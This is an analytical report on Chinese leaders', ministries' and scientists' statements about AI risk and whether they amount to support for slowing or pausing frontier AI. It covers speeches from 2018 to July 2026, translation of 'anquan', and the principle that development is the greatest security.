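# China's official and expert statements on slowing, limiting or pausing frontier AI

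## Who speaks for China on AI, and what counts as restraint

Chinese leaders, ministries, state media and scientists have warned about the risks of artificial intelligence since at least 2018. Some of the warnings concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The question of whether any of these warnings amounts to an offer to hold the technology back became pressing in September 2026, when China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier development as fear-mongering.

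Restraint on AI can take several forms. A pause stops the training or release of models above a given level of capability or computing power, either for a set time or until some condition is met. A reciprocal limit is a restriction that one state accepts if others accept the same one. A government can talk a great deal about AI risk without wanting either, so a reader of Chinese statements has to work out who is speaking, what the Chinese words mean and how much any proposed measure would forbid.

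### Who can speak, and with what weight

The Communist Party ranks above the Chinese state, and a statement's weight depends on the speaker's place in that hierarchy. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary and the country's president, is at the top. The Politburo ranks below him, and its seven-member Standing Committee makes the final decisions on foreign and security policy. The committee includes the premier, Li Qiang, who runs the government. Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and Paul Godwin set out the full ranking in a 2013 study for the series China Strategic Perspectives. Each column below runs from the most to the least authoritative.

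| Leaders | Government and foreign ministry | *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper |
|---|---|---|
| General secretary, president or premier | Statement in the name of the government | Editorial |
| Politburo member or vice-premier | Statement in the name of the foreign ministry | Commentator article |
| Minister or head of a Central Committee department | Statement by a ministry spokesperson | Observer article |
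| Provincial party chief or governor | Spokesperson's comment at a press briefing | Quasi-authoritative commentary |

An official's title may not show how senior they are. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned about disorderly AI competition at Davos in January 2025, is also one of China's top seven officials, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

Godwin and Miller built the ladder to interpret war warnings. In the border crisis with Vietnam, Chinese protests began with regional officials in July 1978 and ended with a government statement on 17 February 1979, the day China attacked. The ladder also helps in reading statements on AI, because an idea that moves up it has gained backing. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) gives an example. In September 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry wrote that AI must always stay under human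 control, but this was soft law from one ministry. In October 2023 Xi included the same idea in his Global AI Governance Initiative, making it a principle of the top leadership.

Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, describes the tifa, a set phrase that leaders settle on internally and then publish, and that officials repeat word for word to show loyalty. A minister's repetition of a tifa is therefore weak evidence of what the minister thinks, but a change of wording by top leaders deserves attention. Wang also warns against counting how often a phrase appears in a speech, because its place in party documents matters more. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, ranks the documents of plenums, the full meetings of the party's Central Committee, among the most authoritative signs of leadership thinking. The July 2024 plenum called for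 oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI.

*Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (The China Project, 2017) reports Miller's view that nothing in the *Global Times*, a nationalist tabloid under the *People's Daily*, is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper and does not speak for its parent. Foreign reporters still like to quote it as the voice of Beijing. Analysts disagree about some other items, such as the *People's Daily* pieces under the pen name Zhong Sheng. Wang treats these as authoritative, if often alarmist, while Michael Swaine, a China scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, came to rate them as at best the upper end of the non-authoritative. Signed articles by individual scholars rank lower still.

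Several ministries and agencies also write about AI. The science ministry handles ethics norms and sent a vice-minister to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the party's main internet regulator, has led the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), researchers at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, wrote in 2024 about chemical and biological misuse and about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. The minister of state security, who is responsible for intelligence and counter-espionage, has also addressed AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

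China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, wrote the country's AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body and reads the framework's second version, from September 2025, as showing how technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risk. On that reading, the framework doesn't show what the Politburo will do. Sheehan adds that several parts of the state are competing to lead on AI governance, so a firm position from one may not commit the others.

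Scientists have no rank in the table, but some matter more than a provincial governor would. Sheehan argues that academics fill the Chinese government's advisory bodies while company heads mostly keep quiet, roughly the reverse of the American pattern. Gao Wen, who directs a major AI laboratory, is the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University holds a Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Xue Lan chaired the committee behind the 2021 ethics norms, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes him as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. It names him and Yao as key policy entrepreneurs, alongside Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. These people speak for themselves when they warn about AI, but officials listen to them.

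### Anquan and the trouble with translation

The Chinese word anquan (安全) covers both safety and security. English uses "safety" for protection against a machine that misbehaves and "security" for protection against an attacker, but a Chinese text may mean either or both. CSET's translation of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* uses "security" for most of the text and includes a translator's note about that choice. The English edition of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)* uses both words within a few lines of each other.

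Whether *anquan* is read as "safety" or "security" can change what a promise means. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment took as a surprising consensus with American developers on safeguards. Alex Colville disagrees in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), pointing to standards that the cyberspace regulator issued in March 2025 under the same word. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, refresh it monthly and cover 31 risks. The list of risks begins with breaches of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to those standards. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) supports Colville's reading, linking the standards to leaders' concern about content the party finds objectionable.

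Colville's case is strong for the regulator's standards and weaker for the party's top documents. Sheehan noted that the plenum's sentence on AI oversight comes in a passage on public safety, near food and drug safety and biosecurity, while generated content is mentioned briefly in a different part. In the public safety passage, anquan seems to mean protection against large-scale accidents. The party's official English version translates it there as "safety", where translators of some earlier documents had used "security". Even so, the follow-up was muddled. An official explainer focused on jobs, privacy and international norms, and only a later *People's Daily* op-ed dealt with the safety of large models.

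Foreign ministry texts can also differ between Chinese and English. Bell (2022), in *'Translators and traitors'*, discusses the ministry's readout (its published summary) of a July 2022 meeting between the Chinese and Australian foreign ministers. Australian media reported that Beijing had made four demands. Kevin Yam, a lawyer, replied that nothing in the English version suggested demands and that the Chinese version was different. Bell attributes the difference to the ministry writing its Chinese text more for readers at home. He would therefore keep the English as a supplement to the Chinese, since it may be closer to what the diplomats said in the room.

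### Three tracks of talks

Many statements on AI come out of meetings, which diplomats classify by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between governments, such as the May 2024 meeting between American and Chinese officials on AI, or the first China–UK dialogue, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported. Track 1.5 talks mix officials with private experts, and Track 2 talks involve only private experts.

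The International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Yao and other Chinese scientists meet Western colleagues, belong to Track 2. So does an exchange between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University, whose members wrote parallel glossaries of AI terms. The glossaries are modest but useful, partly because the Chinese word anquan can mean either "safety" or "security". Only Track 1 talks can commit a state. Track 2 talks are not entirely private in China, though, since a retired vice-minister or a cabinet adviser who takes part can report the discussion to people in office.

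### A scale of restraint

Statements about AI risk differ enormously in how much they would stop anyone from doing. From weakest to strongest:

1. General concern. A government declares that AI is risky and that countries should cooperate. China signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 on these terms; it placed no new requirements on anyone.
2. Risk testing. Developers must look for dangers before release. China does this at home: regulators get access to a public chatbot before launch, and provincial and national authorities must both approve it, though the tests centre on content.
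3. A ban on named behaviours, or red line. Certain things must never happen, such as a system copying itself without human approval.
4. A halt triggered by a condition. If a test finds a certain capability, or a safeguard fails, training or release stops.
5. A general cap or pause. Nobody trains or releases above some level, whatever the tests find.

A red line is a weaker commitment than an agreement to halt when a set trigger is met. Nearly anyone can agree that an AI should not copy itself, but that agreement starts to constrain developers only when it includes a test for copying, a score that counts as failure and a person with the power to switch off the training run. Without these, a red line is closer to a statement of general concern.

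Ng mentions two drafts of a national AI law, each written by a group of Chinese legal scholars. Both single out systems above a certain size, and a cap would need such a threshold. But the drafts place special requirements on large systems without limiting their size, and neither comes from the legislature.

The scale also doesn't account for who a restriction applies to. A strict Chinese rule for Chinese chatbots may rank fairly high on it, but that is no evidence of whether Beijing would sign a limit that also applied in California.

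### Five tests for a statement

A statement's authority depends on where it appears as well as who made it. Officials vet a leader's words before Chinese media print them, but nobody in Beijing has vetted the version in a foreign newspaper, so Godwin and Miller advise care with foreign versions.

Official statements also vary in how specific they are. The 2024 plenum asked for "oversight systems". A later high-level readout listed technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, which Concordia AI considers one of the most specific discussions of AI safety mechanisms in a high-level document. The readout still contains no threshold and no duty to stop.

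It also matters whether the speaker gives anything up. China had a selfish reason to sign the Bletchley Declaration, because its officials have repeatedly worried about being excluded from international rule-making, and signing kept them involved without requiring any sacrifice. Their concern about AI may still be sincere, but the signature can't prove it, whereas a rule that delays a Chinese company's product at least shows that somebody accepted a loss.

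A speech at Davos or a plan like the one China announced at its Shanghai AI conference in July 2025 is partly for foreigners, and some of it may be image-making. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* collects scientists' warnings in Chinese, many of them from events with only Chinese listeners and no foreign publicity. Those were probably not meant to impress Washington. Because China censors public speech, they also show what the authorities allow people to say.

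The last test is whether the statement depends on what others do, as "We will stop if you stop" does and "Everyone should be careful" does not. Only a conditional statement points towards a reciprocal limit. It also deserves some suspicion, because a government that expects the other side to refuse can offer almost anything.

### The July 2024 UN resolution

The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) has China's official backing, but it concerns building AI capacity rather than restraining it. China proposed the resolution, and Fu Cong, its permanent representative to the UN and a former head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, introduced it. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024, according to its record. Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution on global AI cooperation*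 (2024) reports that more than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. Few Chinese texts on AI have both official standing and this much foreign support.

The resolution is about helping poorer countries. China Daily's *Resolution aims to bolster global efforts, advocates equitable access to benefits* (2024) reports Fu's argument for it, that most people, especially in developing countries, had yet to gain real access to AI. The fifteen operative paragraphs cover infrastructure, training, shared research centres, technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and a report from the Secretary-General. In six the Assembly "calls upon" someone to act, and in five it "encourages" them to do so. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states.

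The document contains almost no restrictions. Its preamble acknowledges that improper or malicious design and use of AI could pose risks, and calls for AI systems to be safe, secure and trustworthy. It says states should consider "the benefits and risks" when they scale up open-source AI, and should act against algorithmic bias. It does not cover military uses. It requires no testing, prohibits no behaviour and sets no conditions under which work must stop, so it ranks as general concern on the scale.

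The Assembly treated the speed of AI development as a problem of keeping up. It noted that developing countries struggle with the "rapid acceleration" of the technology and called for building their capacity, without suggesting that the leaders slow down. In the resolution's opening paragraph, it resolves both to minimise AI's risks and to accelerate innovation. The one passage that touches on restrictions between states calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" across the life of an AI system. Given American controls on chip exports to China, that looks like a request for fewer limits.

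The resolution is weak evidence about restraint. It does not require China to give up anything, and no part of it depends on what another state does. It also appeals to the developing countries whose support Beijing wants. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Fu also wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance, but the operative text is narrower, supporting a central UN role in "international development cooperation".

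A few months earlier, China had co-sponsored a firmer text, the American-led resolution of March 2024. It covered testing and evaluation and outside reporting of misuse, so it came a little closer to risk testing, though it too was only a recommendation. China's own follow-up stayed with capacity-building. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced a capacity-building action plan in September 2024, and in December China set up a "Group of Friends" at the UN to promote capacity-building.

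## Leaders' speeches on AI risk at international forums

Chinese leaders and envoys use stronger language about AI risk in speeches to foreign audiences than the UN resolution does. Since 2018 they have warned of a threat to mankind, asked for a stop button and promised to prevent loss of control. They have also complained about exclusive clubs and claimed an equal right to develop AI. Any limit on frontier models would have to satisfy those demands too.

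### 2018: "the threat of AI"

In July 2018, Fu Ying warned about AI in a keynote at China's largest international relations conference. She was then vice-chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. She said that Chinese technologists and policymakers agreed that AI threatened mankind, and that "we should cooperate to preemptively prevent the threat of AI". *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, a 2019 report by the American think tank CNAS, quotes the speech.

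The vice-chair of a legislative committee can't commit the government, but officials told the CNAS author much the same in private. One worried that AI "will lower the threshold of military action", because a state that sends machines risks fewer of its own people. A scholar from a military think tank supported "mechanisms that are similar to arms control" for AI in cybersecurity and military robotics, but thought they would be unusually difficult to set up because AI is cheap, spreads easily and is hard to monitor.

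China's conduct was at odds with Fu's warning. In October 2018 Xi told a Politburo study session that China must hold "the high ground in critical and AI core technologies". The same month an executive of the country's third-largest defence company told a Beijing audience that growing military use of AI was "inevitable". The CNAS report doesn't conclude that the worried officials were insincere, because states have often lamented arms races while taking part in them. That seems fair, but it limits what Fu's warning shows, since a government can fear a race and still refuse to be the first to leave it.

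A more specific text, the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development, came out on the sidelines of the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where China now announces much of its AI diplomacy. According to China Daily's *Security paramount in AI field*, the initiative called for risk assessment and security oversight of "self-improvement and self-replication of machines". Self-improvement in this sense is close to what researchers now call recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human involvement. Xi sent that year's conference a congratulatory letter. When he addressed it in person eight years later, he mentioned neither self-improvement nor self-replication.

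### 2023: the stop button and Xi's initiative

At a UN Security Council debate on AI in July 2023, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, said that the world must ensure "that risks beyond human control do not occur". He also asked that humankind have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments", according to the UN's English record, *Maintenance of international peace and security* (UN Security Council, 2023). China's own English version, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (Zhang, 2023), uses "stop button" instead.

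With either word, Zhang was asking for less than a pause on frontier development. The remark, in a passage about testing AI throughout its life cycle, concerns the ability to intervene. A company could build a working off switch and keep training larger models.

Zhang then said that leading technology companies should "avoid developing or using risky technologies that may have serious negative consequences". Taken literally, this is the strongest call for restraint in any of the speeches discussed here, because it covers developing a technology as well as using it. But Zhang did not say which technologies he meant, how anyone would judge the risk or who would stop a company that disagreed. He also wanted each country to govern AI according to its "own national conditions", which would let each government decide how strict to be.

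The two English versions also differ on whom China blames for technology barriers. In the UN record, China accuses "certain developed countries" of building exclusive clubs to hold others back, while China's own version has the singular "a certain developed country", which almost certainly means the United States.

Three months later Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing, a gathering of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. Chinese officials have cited it ever since. In the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, research and development organisations should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The initiative also proposes testing systems according to their level of risk and managing riskier ones more strictly. On the scale of restraint in the previous section, it combines risk testing with a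 red line on human control that nobody has yet defined.

Much of the rest of the initiative concerns freedom to develop AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". It also asks for AI technology to be made available to the public on open-source terms. The Chinese text, in the Shanghai Development and Reform Commission's *全球人工智能治理倡议* (2023), starts from the principle that development and *anquan* deserve equal weight. It asks all countries, "especially major powers", to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, a request that also applies to China.

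Xi's one institutional proposal was cautious. He expressed China's support for discussions at the UN about setting up an international body to govern AI, but did not describe the body's powers.

The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park followed on 1 November. China's science ministry sent a vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, who referred to the new initiative in his remarks at the opening plenary, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Reuters, quoting an official translation, reported that he offered more "dialogue and communication in AI safety" and insisted that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI". Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023) reported that the delegation asked for developing countries to have more say.

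Wu's attendance was probably more important than what he said. With him there, China joined 27 other countries and the EU in a declaration resolving to support an "internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety".

### 2024: Li Qiang's undefined red line

Premier Li Qiang, the second most senior member of the Chinese Communist Party, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024 that people must control machines, rather than the reverse, and that AI development needed a red line that nobody may cross. Li did not define the line, so although the phrase sounds like a prohibition, developers could not have known whether they were about to cross it.

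In July Li opened WAIC in Shanghai and called for cooperation on innovation, wider access to AI and joint governance. The conference's main product was the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, a general statement of principles. Li had not defined the red line he spoke of at Davos six months earlier, which made it easy to drop, and in Shanghai he emphasized cooperation.

### January 2025: Ding Xuexiang's brakes

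Ding Xuexiang's comparison of AI to a car is probably the best-known Chinese remark on the subject. In *Special address by Ding Xuexiang, Vice-Premier of the People's Republic of China*, Ding (2025) told the Davos forum that globalisation was not a zero-sum game and that China's business environment would only improve. He made the car comparison, including the remark about brakes, after the address, in reply to a question from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. He was not reading a prepared text, but Beijing stood by the answer, since Chinese diplomats published an official account of it the next day.

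Ding Xuexiang compared AI development to driving on an expressway, where a driver "would not feel safe to step on the gas pedal" without being sure that the brake worked, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025).

One can read this as a case for restraint, because Ding made safety a condition of speed. By that logic, a driver with doubtful brakes should slow down or stay off the road. Ding also said that China would not "engage in excessive international competition", and that "disorderly competition" would turn AI governance into a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the UN to play a central role and countries to write "strong and effective rules" together. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research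 Institute (MIRI), lists the passage among Chinese statements that MIRI interprets as a desire to coordinate. MIRI is an American organisation that favours an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for such signals.

Ding's remark about brakes also works as a case for speed, since a driver who trusts the brakes will press the accelerator harder. He then said that China had already put in place "robust regulatory systems" and was confident of managing AI well, which suggests that he thought China's brakes were good enough. He also listed what China wanted from AI, namely economic transition, modernisation and a better life for 1.4 billion people, all of which are reasons to keep developing it.

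How alarmed he sounds depends on the translation. The official account uses "disorderly competition", while MIRI, citing a broadcast of the session, uses "reckless competition". In the version by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, China rejects "unrestrained" competition and wants the "right degree" of innovation. Opposing only excessive or unrestrained competition would still leave China plenty of room to compete.

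The rest of Ding's answer supports reading it as a call for restraint more than his car analogy does. He cited the UN's record on nuclear safety and biosecurity as experience to learn from, and states have accepted binding treaties in both fields. But international inspectors check nuclear material in most countries, while the treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors. Ding did not say which approach he had in mind.

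Ding also did not say who should check the brakes in his comparison of AI to a car. If each country inspects its own AI, the comparison describes ordinary domestic regulation, and China can declare itself satisfied whenever it likes. It would support a reciprocal limit only if someone outside each country had the right to inspect that country's AI. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025) treats the remarks as a restatement of existing policy, and nothing in the official account contradicts that.

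### The rest of 2025: Paris, Shanghai and the UN

Vice-premier Zhang Guoqing represented Xi at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement imposed no limit on frontier models, so signing it required little of Beijing, and the American refusal made China look more cooperative than the United States.

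Fu Ying was also in Paris, as a scholar at Tsinghua University. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*, she recalled a 2019 discussion in Beijing with former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt. She had told them that if China and the United States worked together with the rest of humanity, "we'll find a way to keep AI under control". The alternative she described was that countries would remain at odds and use advanced AI against each other. She admitted that few people now saw much promise in cooperation between China and the United States.

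Fu's remark is conditional, as a reciprocal limit must be. None of the serving leaders quoted here spoke as directly about Washington. But she no longer spoke for the government, and she described the benefit of cooperation without offering to give anything up for it.

In July Li Qiang returned to WAIC, where he called for countries to form a widely accepted governance framework "as soon as possible" and proposed a global organisation for AI cooperation. *Global cooperation key to regulating AI* (2025), a commentary on the speech from the Shanghai Municipal Information Office, reports his warning that AI could become the exclusive domain of a few countries and companies. It adds that Li's proposal would help to stop AI "becoming our master", a larger claim than the warning it reports from him. The conference also released the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025).

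Li urged diplomats to agree on rules "as soon as possible" but did not ask developers to slow down. Two months later, in a September 2025 statement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs set the less urgent goal of "gradually building" a framework. The ministry also called the UN "the main channel in global AI governance" and asked states to stop AI from "becoming an instrument of hegemony". It asked them to resist "the overstretching of the national security concept", which is Beijing's usual description of American technology controls.

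### July 2026: Xi on loss of control

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July 2026 (Vaid, 2026, *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*). He made four points in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), the second on risk. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. They should build systems of law, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Most of these measures had already appeared in the readout of a Politburo study session in April 2025, so Xi was presenting a domestic agenda to the world.

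Xi ended the passage on risk by saying that countries should jointly oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. He paired his strongest commitment on control with an objection to the restrictions China already faces.

Near the end he said that, with AI advancing at "a staggering speed", countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", a term that mattered more to specialists. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford's DigiChina project, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. He had raised the danger at a Politburo session in January, but for future technologies in general.

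Xi's reasoning is clearer in the Chinese sentence than in the official English. In the Chinese, he said that the faster AI advances, the more firmly people must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge the degree of regulation, and the more promptly they must improve measures against loss of control (失控). The sentence takes the speed of AI as given and calls for safeguards to keep up with it, which differs from a call for a pause.

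MIRI quotes the English version of Xi's sentence with its middle removed, so the quotation goes straight from the staggering speed to loss of control. In the omitted words, Xi calls for governance that is "precise and effective". The original Chinese is about getting the degree of regulation right, which can mean avoiding too much as well as too little. Xi did give the warning that MIRI reports, but in the same sentence he also cautioned about how far regulators should go.

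The official English also makes Xi sound more concerned with safety in another place. In the English, China lays "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", but the Chinese uses the phrase from the 2023 initiative, which gives development and *anquan* equal weight.

Xi then compared AI to a horse, saying that good laws let "this fine steed of AI" gallop "with both speed and stability". Zhang had also used a horse as a metaphor for AI in 2023, but his was wild and about to run away. Xi's horse is a *qianlima*, a legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and the purpose of controlling it is to let it run fast without stumbling. Ding had made much the same point with his car metaphor.

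Xi's concrete promises were all about spreading AI. China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, build application centres with six regional groups including the African Union and BRICS, and bring an AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. He also announced that the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Li had proposed a year earlier, had been set up in Shanghai. He gave no number, date or threshold for anything developers should not do.

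Specialists disagree about how much has changed. In DigiChina's collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group describes a "subtle but meaningful posture shift". She writes that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place. She attributes the shift to Chinese models catching up. In her view, the dangers of the most capable models seemed distant to Beijing when Chinese models lagged, but now that China's models are near the frontier, it needs to address those dangers if it wants to lead on governance. She leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

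Arcesati is more doubtful that Xi shares the worries of Western safety researchers. "Control" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The phrase "inherent and secondary risks" might point to flaws in the models, but an essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech used a broader idea of human control that included preserving human judgement and power. Her caution seems right, because a leader can fear losing control to a machine without accepting any particular theory of how it would happen.

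Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China predicts that the domestic consequences will include more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. She also notes that Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, despite the growing risk of releasing powerful models that anyone can download. Governments cannot easily recall a model once it has been released this way, so this part of the speech is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep AI always under human control.

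### What recurs and what has changed

Four themes run through the speeches: human control, the UN, technology barriers and the needs of developing countries.

| Theme | Zhang, July 2023 | Xi's initiative, October 2023 | Ding, January 2025 | Xi, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | Ability to press a "stop button" | AI "always remains under human control" | A brake that works | AI "always under human control"; "forestall loss of control" |
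| The UN | "Central coordinating role" | Discussions on a new international body | "A central role" | "Important role" |
| Barriers and rivalry | Against "exclusive small clubs" | Against "exclusive groups" and monopolies | Against "disorderly competition" | Against "overstretching the national security concept" |
| Developing countries | Equal access to AI | Open-source technology | AI must not be for "rich countries and rich people" | Training places and application centres |

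In 2023 an ambassador spoke of "risks beyond human control", and in 2026 the general secretary said "loss of control" in a public speech devoted to AI. The idea has gained authority within the party, much as the idea of human control did earlier.

Leaders described the dangers in stronger terms over the same period, but their demands on developers did not become stricter. Xi's 2026 speech does not call for a stop button or advise companies to avoid developing risky technologies. Only Zhang's sentence would have told anyone not to build something, and Xi did not repeat it.

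The language on the UN became weaker. In September 2025 it was the "main channel", but in July 2026, in the speech that announced WAICO, Xi asked countries to recognise its "important role". A change of wording in one speech may mean little. But China now has WAICO in Shanghai, which Schaefer regards as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies. She won't believe it is gaining traction until a broader range of countries joins. Without the United States, WAICO could spread Chinese technology and standards, but it could not limit what American companies train.

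None of the speeches proposes a cap on computing power or capability, a halt to training, or a binding limit on frontier models. Li did not specify what his red line would prohibit, and no one was responsible for enforcing Zhang's advice. Ding's "strong and effective rules" could have become binding, but no one wrote them. Xi's emergency response systems might one day include an order to shut a model down, but he did not say so or describe any arrangement in which China would stop if others did.

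Chinese leaders' complaints about barriers are harder to reconcile with some limits on AI than with others. Wu said every country has an equal right to develop AI, and a cap set at today's frontier could lock in the leading country's advantage. If Washington enforced such a cap by withholding chips, it would be using the "unilateral coercive measures" that Xi's initiative opposes. A limit that bound both sides equally and let each verify the other's compliance would be easier to reconcile with Xi's objection to placing one country's security above another's. No Chinese leader has proposed such a limit in these speeches, but an American offer on those terms would be harder for Beijing to reject on its own stated principles.

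## The principle that "development is the greatest security"

Ding's brake metaphor and Xi's horse metaphor both present safety as a way of going faster. The Party phrase "development is the greatest security" expresses a similar idea more bluntly. Taken literally, it is an objection to any proposed pause, since a country that stopped developing would make itself less safe. Yin Hejun, the science minister, applied the phrase to AI in 2024, but it is older and began as a point about poverty.

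### From Deng to Xi

Deng Xiaoping, who led China's economic reforms from the late 1970s, told officials on a tour of the south in early 1992 that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). The Soviet Union had just collapsed. Deng warned that China faced a dead end without reform, growth and better living standards, so he already saw development as a condition of survival.

In the same 1992 talks, Deng told officials to work with both hands, one for reform and the other for fighting crime, and to keep both firm. Chinese writers on AI still use this formula. Xu Yao (2025), in *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, describes Beijing's approach as "two hands, both strong", one advancing development and the other safeguarding security. People who want to rush ahead and people who want controls can therefore both cite the talks.

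Xi gave security much more weight. In April 2014 he set out a "holistic" concept of national security, which covers the economy and culture as well as the military. He called development the foundation of security and security the condition for development. A month later, at a summit on Asian security in Shanghai, he spoke to foreign governments about poverty and regional conflict and said that for most Asian countries development means the greatest security (发展就是最大安全).

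The phrase also has a negative form, "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). The *People's Daily* made a similar claim in February 2024, in a text that appeared in English as China Daily's *Development is the foundation and priority for nation's security* (2024): "If development comes to a halt, the foundation of security will be weakened." It argued that only economic, scientific and technological strength lets China withstand shocks, and complained that other countries still controlled some of China's core technologies. In the next paragraph it called security "an important guardian for development" and wanted officials to give risk prevention more prominence. The dangers it listed were property, local government debt, small banks, food and energy. By "halt" it meant a halt to the whole economy, not to the training of large AI models.

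Zhang Ming, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, used the phrase against security-minded people in China. Wong reports in *Chinese economist calls for balance between development, security in US rivalry* that Zhang argued shortly after the November 2024 American election that Washington deliberately creates tension to draw China's attention away from development. He called excessive focus on security a "trap" and said that "development provides the greatest security". He was discussing economic policy, but a listener who agreed with him could easily see an American call for an AI pause as another such distraction.

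### Yin Hejun's essay

Yin's essay had appeared in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine that the Cyberspace Administration oversees, by 14 May 2024, when Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* quoted it in English. Yin called AI the "largest variable in the restructuring of overall national competitiveness" and the new focus of competition between great powers. He wanted China to improve its governance of AI on the principle that "development is the greatest security", and to put "equal emphasis on development and governance". He also warned against suppressing innovation through improper governance.

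Yin's second formula is easy to confuse with a more common one. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 gives equal weight to development and *anquan*, whereas Yin, in Concordia AI's translation, pairs development with governance. The change fits the principle that development is the greatest security, whether or not Yin intended it. If more development brings more security, it makes little sense to weigh one against the other. Governance can still accompany development, as the rules that keep it orderly, but an official who took Yin literally would rarely have a reason to give up some development for the sake of safety.

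The rest of the essay is milder. Yin cited China's recent ethics rules, said that AI legislation was progressing in an orderly way and referred favourably to Britain's AI Safety Summit. He said little about the safety of frontier models. At WAIC that July, he said that "we must ensure that AI is always subject to human oversight", Xinhua Silk Road reported. Concordia AI considers the essay complex and ambivalent, which seems fair.

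Officials' actions that spring fit Yin's priorities. In its March 2024 annual work report, the government launched an "AI+" initiative to spread applications and didn't mention large models. Li Qiang and the head of China's economic planning agency each visited AI laboratories around the same time. Concordia AI found only one brief reference to AI safety in the public material on those visits, on a slide that the Beijing Academy of AI had shown to Li.

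### Why a halt might raise the risk

None of these texts lays out the whole argument against a pause, but it's fairly easy to reconstruct:

1. A country that falls behind in a decisive technology is at the mercy of those ahead, and AI is such a technology.
2. Only a state that can build advanced AI can understand it, police it and defend against it.
3. A halt keeps a country behind and leaves it no better at controlling the technology, so the halt raises the risk.

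The first step is a long-standing idea in China, where schoolchildren learn that foreign powers invaded because the country was weak. Gao Wen's "development is paramount" relies on much the same reasoning. So does state security minister Chen Yixin's complaint that advanced nations are maliciously blocking latecomers. After ChatGPT appeared, scholars from Huaqiao University argued in *A Reshaped World?* that leadership in AI would affect which countries set standards, raise their productivity and control information. Chinese officials can reasonably worry about these effects.

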